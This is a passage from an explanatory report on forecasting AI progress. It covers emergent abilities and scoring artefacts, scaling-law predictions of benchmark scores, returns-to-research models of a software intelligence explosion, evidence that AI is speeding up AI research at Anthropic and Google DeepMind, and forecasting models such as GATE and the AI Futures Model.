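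Wei and colleagues already saw that scoring might explain part of this. A test that gives credit only for a perfect answer hides improvement in the intermediate steps. On six of the emergent tasks, the loss on the correct answer had been falling while the scores were still close to chance. They thought the scoring explanation was incomplete because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice questions, which have no intermediate steps to get wrong.

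In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps came from the scoring. Their model is the multi-step calculation applied to tokens. If the probability of getting each token right rises smoothly, the probability of getting all L tokens right is that number to the power L, which stays near zero and then shoots up. They tested the idea in several ways:

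- They rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong digits instead of the share of perfect answers, and the jump became a smooth rise.
- They kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, and found that even the small models were sometimes right. A test with 100 questions cannot measure a success rate of 0.1 per cent.
- They looked at which scoring rules had produced the published jumps on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks. More than 92 per cent came from two all-or-nothing rules, one for exact answers and one for multiple-choice questions.
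- They rescored Google's LaMDA on multiple-choice tasks by the probability it gave to each option, and its jumps disappeared too.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" created artificial jumps in the measured performance of image-recognition models by counting a set of images as correct only if the model classified all of them correctly. The paper claimed that some reported emergent abilities of language models were products of the analysis, but not that language models cannot have such abilities.

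Their reply is convincing for arithmetic, but later work found jumps that remain when the scoring changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) measured the probability of the correct option on MMLU and on C-Eval, a Chinese equivalent. Performance still stayed flat until the pre-training loss fell below a certain level, and then rose. Wei and colleagues are also still right that nobody could have predicted when the jump would come from the strict scores of smaller models. A smoother score found afterwards explains the jump, but it helps forecasters only if they choose it in advance.

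### Abilities that appear suddenly inside the model

More direct evidence for real jumps comes from watching small models during training. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied five sizes of the Pythia language model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs at each size that differed only in their random starting values. In one test, the model saw a sequence of numbers and then most of the same sequence again, and had to continue the repetition. The probability it gave to the right number stayed very low for much of the training, then jumped between one saved version and the next. This measure gives credit for partial progress, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot have caused the jump.

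The leap coincided with a change in the model's attention heads, the components that select which earlier tokens to use. Some heads had begun attending to the previous token, and others to the token to be copied. The team took these attention patterns from the version just after the leap and imposed them on the version just before it. The earlier version could then do most of what the later one could, so the missing patterns had been the bottleneck.

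Larger models learned the patterns earlier on average, but the timing varied widely between runs. Some of the smallest models never learned them, while all ten runs succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found a similar split among models trained to add numbers, which fell into two groups, one that could handle longer sums and one that could not. Scale changed the odds of landing in the better group. Since developers can afford only one training run at the largest size, the same smooth change in the odds can look like a breakthrough or like no progress, depending on luck.

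These experiments used small models and simple tasks, and nobody has shown that a major ability of a frontier model arrived this way. But they show how loss can fall smoothly even when a model learns individual skills suddenly. The loss is an average over a huge variety of tokens, so one new skill barely changes it, and many skills learned at different times add up to a smooth curve.

### Predicting benchmark scores

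If abilities depend on loss, and loss follows a scaling law, a forecaster could predict a future model's loss and convert it into a benchmark score. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked how often this conversion works in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They plotted scores against a simple transformation of the loss for 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. Only 18 tasks, or 39 per cent, came close to a straight line. On the others, scores fell as the loss improved, rose and fell, scattered widely, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

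The choice of text for measuring loss also mattered. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, two training datasets gave the same relation between loss and score when the researchers measured loss on web text. When they measured it on computer code, one dataset seemed much better. The 39 per cent figure comes from only one set of small experiments, but it is a poor record for a method that forecasters might apply to an untested ability.

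A team at Apple had more success by leaving out the loss. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted accuracy Q directly to training compute C:

−ln Q = A/C^α

For multiple-choice tests, the Apple team first rescaled Q so that the score expected from guessing counts as zero. The formula has the same shape as Schaeffer and colleagues' model of all-or-nothing scoring, in which the loss per token falls as a power of scale and an answer counts only if all L tokens are right. The team fitted the formula to models trained with up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and used it to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Across twelve benchmarks, the average error was 2 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on a science test to 5.6 on school mathematics problems. In a separate comparison,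 the direct method had an average error of 1.5 points, compared with 4.4 to 4.7 for methods that predicted loss first. Those methods often fitted the smaller models better, but their errors compounded.

This success was limited in scope. A factor of 6.7 is little more than a year's growth in the largest training runs, and every model used the same design and a fixed mixture of data. When the team trained on general web text alone, scores in code and mathematics stayed at chance. The team also used only models that scored at least 5 points above chance, because results below that were too noisy. So the method can predict how fast an ability will improve once it has appeared, but not when it will first appear.

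Researchers can see an ability coming earlier by measuring how much probability a model gives to the right answer before it ever produces that answer. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) did this for mathematics, trivia and programming tests on which its models scored close to zero, and the results of all its training runs fell on a single curve when plotted against loss. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) used such measures to choose between training datasets, and found that they made five benchmarks over 80 per cent predictable with 0.01 per cent of the final compute. But picking the better of two datasets is easier than predicting the score either will produce.

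Part of the conflict between these results comes from data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) builds on a finding that models trained on the same data have equal abilities when they have equal loss, whatever their size or design. Forecasters can therefore use loss to judge a new architecture, but not a new dataset. This restriction is serious because Patel and Han attributed more of the progress between 2019 and 2025 to data than to models. Even with fixed data, results in other fields can be erratic. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) found that, in models that read molecules written as text, loss fell steadily with scale while performance on practical tasks varied widely.

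Poor tuning explains another part. The 2026 study fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested those laws on a model with 268 million. With 4 combinations of training settings per size, no law was visible, and the law was accurate only with 256. Small models are far more sensitive to these settings than large ones, so small experiments with too little tuning can hide a regular trend. Careful tuning makes predictions of loss more reliable, but forecasters can still estimate how loss translates into an ability only from models that already have it.

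### Telling the causes apart

Three different things can make an ability look sudden, and each leaves a forecaster with a different amount of warning.

| Cause | Result when partial progress counts | Example | Possible warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Smooth improvement that was already useful | A translation test that accepts only one exact wording | Partial credit, more questions |
| A threshold in the task | Smooth improvement in the steps, but no useful result until nearly all succeed | A program that must run without a fault | Error rate per step, many repeated attempts |
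| A change in what the model learned | The jump remains | Attention patterns for copying a sequence | Repeated small training runs, which give only odds |

The same test can belong in either of the first two rows. GPT-3's progress in addition looks smooth when scored by the number of correct digits, but an accountant can't use a total with one wrong digit. Whether the jump is an illusion depends on what people need the answer for. For a dangerous ability such as breaking into a computer network, the complete result is usually what matters.

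### Why a gain near a threshold shows most

An algorithmic improvement can be the same size in every model and still have very different visible effects. Suppose a new method halves the loss per step, which in the first example was worth a tenfold increase in compute. Since success is e^(−n × loss), halving the loss takes the square root of the success rate:

| Success before | Success after | Gain in points |
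|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 1 |
| 1% | 10% | 9 |
| 25% | 50% | 25 |
| 81% | 90% | 9 |
| 98% | 99% | 1 |

The compute-equivalent gain is tenfold in every row, but the visible gain ranges from 1 to 25 points. Researchers who try the method while all models are still failing may dismiss it, and those who try it a year later may announce a breakthrough. A large rise in one score does not by itself show a large algorithmic advance.

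The S-shaped curve behind the Epoch Capabilities Index has the same property. A gain in capability that lifts a benchmark score from 38 to 62 per cent in the middle of the curve lifts it only from 1.8 to 4.7 per cent near the bottom. Ho and colleagues note that forecasting is especially hard before scores reach the steep part. They suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because nearly all the scores on them come from the flat part at the bottom. If so, forecasts would put gains on those benchmarks too late.

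Near the threshold, a modest gain can also trigger a second one, because reinforcement learning starts to work once a model sometimes succeeds. Detecting those first successes can take many attempts. If a model succeeds 0.5 per cent of the time, a tester needs about 600 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one success. In the 50-step example, cutting that model's errors tenfold would raise its success rate to 61 per cent.

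## When AI systems speed up AI research

AI companies now use their own models to write code, run experiments and analyse the results. This can create a feedback loop in which better models speed up research on algorithms, and better algorithms produce better models. A trend fitted to years when people did nearly all the research would then underestimate later progress. The loop could run without new chips, because more efficient algorithms let a company run more AI systems doing research, or more capable ones, on the hardware it already has. Researchers call a self-sustaining acceleration on fixed hardware a software intelligence explosion. Whether one is possible depends largely on how fast improvements become harder to find.

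### Returns to research

The parameter that describes this is returns to research, written r. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the usual way to estimate it:

r = (growth rate of algorithmic efficiency)/(growth rate of research input)

Some estimates count only researchers as input, and others add the compute for experiments. Epoch AI uses an equivalent definition, in which doubling all the research done so far multiplies efficiency by 2^r. If A is efficiency and R is the total research to date, both set to 1 at the start, then

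A = R^r

Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. The research they do in a month is proportional to A, because doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before, but twice as many researchers are doing it, so it takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long. If r is 0.5, each doubling needs four times as much research as the last and takes twice as long. If r is 2, each doubling needs only 1.41 times as much research and takes 0.71 times as long.

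The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months:

| r | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fourth doubling | Time for a thousandfold gain (ten doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 512 years |
| 0.8 | 7.1 months | 8.5 months | 10.1 months | 12 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.25 | 5.2 months | 4.5 months | 4.0 months | 2.9 years |
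| 2 | 4.2 months | 3.0 months | 2.1 months | 20 months |

Progress continues but slows when r is below 1, and accelerates when r is above 1. With r at 2, even an unlimited number of doublings would take less than 21 months. No real process can do this, so the formula must fail at some point, but efficiency might improve enormously before then.

Published estimates of r are very uncertain and fall on both sides of 1. Epoch AI notes that many of them assume algorithms improve threefold a year, which may be too low. If research input has also tripled every year, threefold progress gives an r of 1. Tenfold progress, the best guess in the same essay, gives an r of ln(10)/ln(3), or about 2.1. Whether the model produces an explosion can therefore depend on which estimate of algorithmic progress is used.

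Tadepalli separates two effects that a single r combines. More capable systems can take over a larger share of research tasks, while more efficient ones produce more research per unit of compute on the tasks they already do. In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough, and neither can make up for the other. Recent capability progress is probably fast enough, but efficiency progress is close to the minimum required. An explosion occurred in 49 per cent of simulations that drew the uncertain quantities at random, and the rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45 per cent of the uncertainty.

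### Gains that need larger training runs

These estimates of r come from years in which training runs kept growing. If a method's benefit depends on scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer, part of the measured progress came from the extra compute. In Davidson's hypothetical example, mixture-of-experts models are 1.1 times as efficient as dense ones in small training runs and 4 times as efficient in very large ones. A company that adopts the method and then enlarges its training runs will eventually record a fourfold gain. During an explosion with fixed hardware, the company could not enlarge its runs nearly as much, so the gain would stay much smaller. An estimate of r based on the fourfold gain would therefore be too high.

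The error could determine whether a forecast predicts an intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the possibility that algorithms would improve half as fast if training compute stayed constant. This would halve r and could "very plausibly block" an explosion. In the table, halving r from 2 to 1 turns accelerating progress into steady exponential growth.

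Davidson's reply of November 2026 accepts the objection but argues that the error is probably small in the estimates that AI companies make internally. Suppose a company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10^25. With the 2025 algorithms, it would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model. The usual calculation gives an efficiency gain of

10^26/(3 × 10^25) = 3.3

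To imitate fixed hardware, the company should instead train a smaller model with the 2026 algorithms and 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that model, the gain is

(2.5 × 10^25)/10^25 = 2.5

These numbers are illustrative. On a logarithmic scale, a 2.5-fold gain is about three-quarters of a 3.3-fold gain, so r falls by about a quarter. An r of 2 would fall to 1.5 and still allow an explosion, but an r of 1.3 would fall just below 1.

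The error stays fairly small in this example because the company compares each year's algorithms with those of the year before. Compute grows only threefold in that time, and the growing advantage of much older inventions does not count as new progress. A study that measures a decade of progress against the LSTM counts far more of that advantage. Davidson guesses that companies measure progress every few months, which would reduce the error further. If all of a year's progress came from a method as scale-dependent as the transformer, a threefold increase in compute would inflate the measured gain by a factor of 1.5 to 1.6, compared with 1.33 in Davidson's example.

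Correcting one year at a time may also leave some of the error. The calculation gives each generation of algorithms as much compute as the previous generation had, and that amount still rises from year to year. During an explosion, compute would stay at roughly the same level through many generations, and some methods invented in the third or fourth generation might need more compute than that to work at all. A company could test for this by training small models with algorithms developed several years apart, and Davidson urges companies to publish such data.

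In the February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho gave scale-dependence more weight and leaned towards thinking an explosion would not happen, but still put the chance of a 100,000-fold improvement within a year of automating AI research at about 15 per cent. One reason to doubt the compute bottleneck is that progress may come from better data. Ho points out that capabilities improved during the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do. AI researchers might therefore make rapid progress by building better practice tasks for reinforcement learning.

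### Scarce compute for experiments

Researchers need compute to test ideas as well as to train the final model. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that look good in small experiments but fail in large ones. A company with fixed hardware can't run a large experiment for each of a million AI researchers.

Speeding up one part of a process also makes the next slowest part the bottleneck. For example, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people at Anthropic could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it.

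Estimates differ widely on how much more productive Anthropic's staff would have to be to double the company's overall progress. Anthropic estimated that this would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disputes this. If the observed gain was fourfold, Anthropic's estimate implies that staff would have to work about 40 times as fast, whereas Redwood guesses that about 5 times would be enough.

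To put these figures into the growth model, suppose the pace of research rises as a power of the researchers' speed. If a fivefold speed-up is needed to double the pace, the power is 0.43, and if a 40-fold speed-up is needed, it is 0.19. Doubling efficiency then raises the pace of research by a factor of 2^0.43 or 2^0.19 instead of 2, and r has to exceed 2.3 or 5.3 for progress to accelerate. The true thresholds are probably lower, because better algorithms also mean that some experiments need less compute. But progress would not accelerate with r only slightly above 1 if experiments remained a serious bottleneck.

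### Dividing and recombining the work

Even with unlimited compute, a company could not put an unlimited number of researchers to good use. Trammell (2026) compares research with manufacturing in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Two identical factories make twice as many goods as one, but two teams that discover the same algorithm are worth little more than one team. A larger research force helps only if it can divide the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results. Standard growth models allow for diminishing returns but leave out this limit, and assume that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast.

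Trammell identifies two bottlenecks. The first is that some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. A project that needs six week-long experiments in sequence takes at least six weeks, however many agents are available. More chips allow more such sequences to run side by side, but only faster chips or better methods can shorten each one. The second bottleneck is coordination. A million AI researchers have to avoid duplicating each other's work and learn from each other's results. Copies of one model tend to share biases, so many of them may pursue the same idea.

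The tools for coordinating research can themselves improve. One example is Anthropic's agent teams, which let many AI agents work on the same project. Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology and argues that the outcome depends on how fast it advances:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the supply of research grows, the ordinary model holds and r decides the outcome.
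- If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens, only later.
- If it can do no more than sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the pace of progress once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

In this model, an r below 1 still rules out an explosion at fixed hardware, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees one. Nobody has measured how fast parallelization technology improves. AI agents may be easier to coordinate than people, because they can start with identical knowledge and share code and experimental records without years of education. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time gain when AI agents replace human researchers. AI could also speed up research in ways that don't depend on the number of agents, for example if each system gets better at judging which experiments to run.

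Forethought considers data a weaker limit. Companies now improve their training data partly by collecting the work of human experts, and systems that surpass those experts would have to produce better data themselves. AI systems also learn methods from millions of human-written explanations, which will not exist for the methods they invent. Forethought argues that these handicaps slow every stage of improvement by about the same proportion. If every doubling took 50 per cent longer, a thousandfold gain with r at 2 would take 30 months instead of 20, but each doubling would still take less time than the last.

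### Searching for better combinations

AI agents can already test combinations of training methods. An agent edits the training program, runs it, and keeps the change if the resulting loss is lower than the best so far. Because a computer scores each attempt, many agents can work at once with little human supervision. This relaxes Weitzman's limit on testing, at least the part that comes from human labor.

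A search can save compute by starting with small runs and repeating only the most promising candidates at a larger size. Testing every pair of 100 methods at 10^18 FLOP and repeating only the best 100 pairs at 10^20 takes 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP, about 33 times less than testing every pair at the larger size. This two-stage search is likely to discard scale-dependent methods unless it also includes tests at several sizes.

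Prime Intellect's agents needed about 10,000 runs to achieve a 2 per cent gain in the nanoGPT speedrun, enough runs to test every pair of 100 methods twice. At METR's rough rate of 16 hours for each 1 per cent, human contestants in the main competition would have needed about 32 hours for a gain of that size. The comparison is loose because the agents worked in a branch with stricter rules, where improvements may be harder to find. Even so, using thousands of runs to replace a few days of human work makes sense only when each run takes little compute, as in the speedrun but not at the scale of a frontier model.

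Large searches also produce false discoveries. Identical training runs give slightly different results by chance, and the best of 10,000 equally good recipes would appear about four standard deviations better than average. Agents therefore have to rerun the recipes that appear best before building on them.

The speedrun could also help measure the limits on parallel work. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents a problem of this kind for a fixed period. If progress stops rising with group size, the extra agents are mostly duplicating work or getting in each other's way. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how far those tools raise the limit.

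### What the companies' own data show

The most detailed evidence that AI is already speeding up its own development comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Evaluators spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

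Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give between 1.1 and 2.9. When models from all developers are included, the figure is 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors.

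A rough check with Epoch AI's public index gives a similar figure for the industry. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, or about 19 points a year. That is 1.4 times the 14 points a year that Epoch has measured since late 2024. Two models are too few to establish a new trend, but a smaller acceleration, with Anthropic ahead of the average, now looks more likely than a general doubling of the pace.

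METR confidently rules out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the current acceleration, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) bases forecasts of automated research on this estimate, interpreting it to mean that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. This matches 80 per cent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 is 1.74. Applying the same share to METR's wider range gives 1.2 to 2.4 times.

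Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The acceleration may also be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade. METR's staff understood that AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of model training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers described early signs that it soon might. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

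Anthropic also measures how much of the research its models do. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI developers publish this information, along with two other kinds. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*. Anthropic collected about 15,000 research and development tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how the company carries out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the degree of automation on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude led less than 1 per cent of the work in February and about 26 per cent in August, but none of the work was fully autonomous.

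The rise from 1 to 26 per cent in six months is based on Claude's ratings of its own contribution, and the tasks Claude leads may not be the ones that limit progress. Measures of output have a similar weakness. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that a typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* accounts for how demanding the code was. It reports that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, merged code that represented very high effort on about 8 per cent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from about 2 per cent a year earlier.

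By contrast, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more compute, which METR had ruled out as a cause at Anthropic, and to greater organisational investment.

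Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, gave a different account a few weeks later. In an interview published on 29 November and covered in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026), he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. The situation may have changed since the October report, or he may have meant faster releases rather than a faster rise in capability. A general statement in an interview is weaker evidence than an index, but the October figures may already be out of date.

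Even if METR's estimate is right, we can't infer from it whether r is above 1. By definition, algorithmic efficiency grows at r times the growth rate of research input. If AI makes research input grow twice as fast for a year, algorithms will improve twice as fast whether r is 0.5 or 2. That boost can come from handing more tasks to AI, which has to end when no tasks are left. Progress would fade if r is 0.5 and accelerate if r is 2 only after that point, and only if the supply of chips stopped growing. Anthropic has not reached that point, since people still lead most of its research.

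## How forecasters project progress

Forecasters turn evidence of this kind into predictions in four main ways. They extend a trend, multiply the growth rates of compute and efficiency, simulate the research process, or collect people's judgements. All four have to account for future advances, and most do so without assigning them a probability.

### Extending a trend

Trend extrapolation needs only a series of scores and their dates. The forecaster chooses a measure, a period and a type of curve, fits the curve to the scores and extends it to a later date. For example, Epoch AI estimates that progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has averaged 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. At that pace, the record of 174 that Claude Fable 5.2 set in November 2026 would rise to 188 by November 2027.

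This calculation depends on where the line starts, because Claude Fable 5.2 scored five or six points above the earlier trend. If the excess is temporary, the forecaster should start from the old line and predict 182 or 183 for November 2027. If the excess is a lasting gain, the prediction is 188. If the slope has risen to the 19 points a year seen between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2, the prediction is 193. The lowest and highest of these one-year forecasts differ by about nine months of progress at the old pace.

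The slope of a trend line fitted to past progress already includes the effects of past advances, such as better data, new optimisers and reinforcement learning. Extending the line therefore assumes that new advances will keep arriving at about the average rate of the fitted period. A forecaster who also adds a bonus for future breakthroughs counts them twice, unless there is reason to expect more or larger ones than in that period.

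That assumption is doubtful if the period includes an unusual gain. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a simulation of AI development, Daniel Kokotajlo suggests that progress sped up in 2024 because companies were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning. They could not keep expanding it at that pace once it took up most of their training compute, so Kokotajlo expected growth to fall back towards its long-run average. Three months later, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that new models had stayed on the fast trend. Kokotajlo cut the assumed doubling time of the time horizon from 5.5 months to 4, and Eli Lifland cut it to 4.5. Over two years, the horizon grows 21-fold if it doubles every 5.5 months and 64-fold if it doubles every 4.

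The choice of measure also determines the shape of the curve, since benchmark scores can level off while time horizons keep doubling. If the error rate halves every two years, a score of 80 per cent rises to 90 and then 95, but a straight line through the first two values would wrongly predict 100. Fogelson and colleagues show that if errors fall as a power of compute, plotting the logarithm of the error rate against the logarithm of compute gives a straight line.

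Time horizons also depend on the tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the 50 per cent horizon about 20 times higher on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's task suite. Its author had expected a factor of about 4. A factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings, or 17 months at a doubling time of 4 months. Forecasters who agree on the trend can therefore disagree by well over a year about when the horizon will reach one month if they have different tasks in mind.

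### Multiplying growth rates

An effective-compute projection separates the causes that a trend line combines. If spending on training grows by a factor g_i each year, operations per dollar by g_h and algorithmic efficiency by g_a, then effective compute after t years is

C_0 × (g_i × g_h × g_a)^t

where C_0 is its value today. The first two factors multiply to the growth in training compute. Suppose that training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, a little slower than the recent 5-fold, and that efficiency grows 3-fold. Effective compute then grows 4.1 × 3 = 12.3-fold a year, or about 150-fold in two years.

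A one-off advance fits easily into this calculation. If a new method gives a compute-equivalent gain of 10, the time the trend would have taken to deliver the same gain is

ln(10)/ln(12.3) = 0.92 years

or about 11 months. If efficiency grows 10-fold a year instead of 3-fold, effective compute grows 41-fold, and the same advance is worth ln(10)/ln(41) = 0.62 years, or 7.4 months. The size of a jump in months thus depends on the rate of ordinary progress, which researchers know only roughly. The conversion does not require knowing how much capability a doubling of effective compute adds, as long as effective compute drives the whole trend.

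An advance also equals more months of ordinary progress when that progress is slow. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Training runs can grow faster than that only temporarily, by taking a larger share of the chips. If their growth fell to 2.5-fold a year while efficiency kept growing 3-fold, the tenfold advance would equal 14 months of progress.

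Forecasters can also double-count large advances here, because the average yearly efficiency rate already includes them. The 2024 study behind the 3-fold figure attributes a 7-fold gain to the transformer. Suppose one such gain occurred during nine years in which efficiency improved 3-fold a year. The total improvement is 3^9, or about 19,700-fold. Dividing by 7 leaves about 2,800-fold over the nine years, or 2.4-fold a year. A forecaster who models transformer-sized advances separately should therefore use 2.4-fold as the ordinary yearly rate and multiply by the gain from each advance.

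To predict when AI will reach a particular ability, a forecaster also needs to estimate how much effective compute that ability requires. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated this threshold for AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution. She based it on the compute that training a human brain would take, and her median date for such AI was 2050. Later models also use a threshold, but they simulate how the growth rates change along the way.

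### Simulating the economy and the research process

*GATE* (2025) describes one such simulation, which Epoch AI built from three linked modules. The first converts spending on chips and research into effective compute, the second calculates what share of work tasks AI can do with that compute, and the third calculates economic output. Some of the output is reinvested in AI, so automation can fund more automation. An imaginary planner decides how much to invest and consume each year to maximize the value people get from consumption over time.

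Algorithmic efficiency S grows with research spending I according to the equation

growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

Here θ is the general productivity of research, λ is how strongly spending raises the pace, and φ is how quickly ideas become harder to find. If φ is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that the same budget buys. When efficiency and spending both grow at steady rates, efficiency grows λ/φ times as fast, so λ/φ corresponds to the returns to research, r. Hardware efficiency follows an equation of the same form, but better hardware helps only with new chips, while better software raises the value of every existing chip. The model also includes physical limits on efficiency and higher costs for companies that try to build data centres very quickly.

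In GATE, extra compute at the time of use can replace some training compute, which is roughly what reasoning models do. In one example, the largest training run has 10^30 FLOP, and developers can use 100 times as much compute per task. If each hundredfold increase in compute per task replaces a tenfold increase in training compute, the system can do the same tasks as one trained with 10^31 FLOP. But this trade-off has a fixed limit, and the efficiency equation produces only smooth growth. The user can model an unknown advance only by restarting the simulation with a higher S or θ. An optional part of the model makes investors uncertain about how much compute automation requires, which usually makes them invest more cautiously.

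The GATE paper acknowledges that its model reduces algorithmic progress to one dimension and ignores differences between small and large scales. The model therefore cannot represent a method like the transformer, whose advantage grew with the size of training runs. According to the AI Futures Project, GATE's median parameters give a date of 2034 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost everything people can.

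The AI Futures Model focuses on AI research rather than the whole economy. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a leading company's entire programming staff. The second is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which also matches the best human researcher in research taste, the ability to choose promising experiments and learn from the results. The model then simulates AI systems improving themselves until they reach superintelligence.

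The original version began with METR's time horizons. The user guesses what horizon an Automated Coder would need, and the model calculates the effective compute at which the trend reaches it. It then simulates how compute, human researchers and partial automation change the pace. Important inputs include how much harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last, how severely a shortage of compute for experiments limits research, and how fast AI improves at research taste. Some inputs come from data and others are intuitive guesses. The model runs many simulations, each with values drawn at random from the ranges its authors consider plausible, and produces a distribution of dates.

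The assumed shape of the time-horizon trend alone can move a forecast by years. With Kokotajlo's December 2025 settings, replacing a curve that steepens over time with a plain exponential delayed the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. Also using a doubling time of 4 months moved the date up to 2030.

None of the three stages includes a new learning method as a separate event. Lifland and Kokotajlo instead adjust the results by judgement. Lifland moved the median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and possible data shortages, and put the 90th percentile at 2085. Kokotajlo kept the median but made both very early and very late dates more likely. He also asked whether the model should include a yearly chance that a new paradigm changes the slope.

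### Two revisions in 2026

By August 2026 the group had found two alternatives to time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimates the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder from either AI companies' revenue or coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. A simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median inputs were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes log2(19) = 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

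Nobody knows the present uplift precisely. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4, whereas a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought its figures were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. With the other inputs unchanged, an uplift of 4 gives a date in autumn 2027, 1.2 gives spring 2029 and 1.04 gives spring 2030. The three ways of setting the threshold produced similar dates in the full model. This is some reassurance about the threshold, but the rest of the simulation is the same in all three cases, so any errors in it could affect all three dates.

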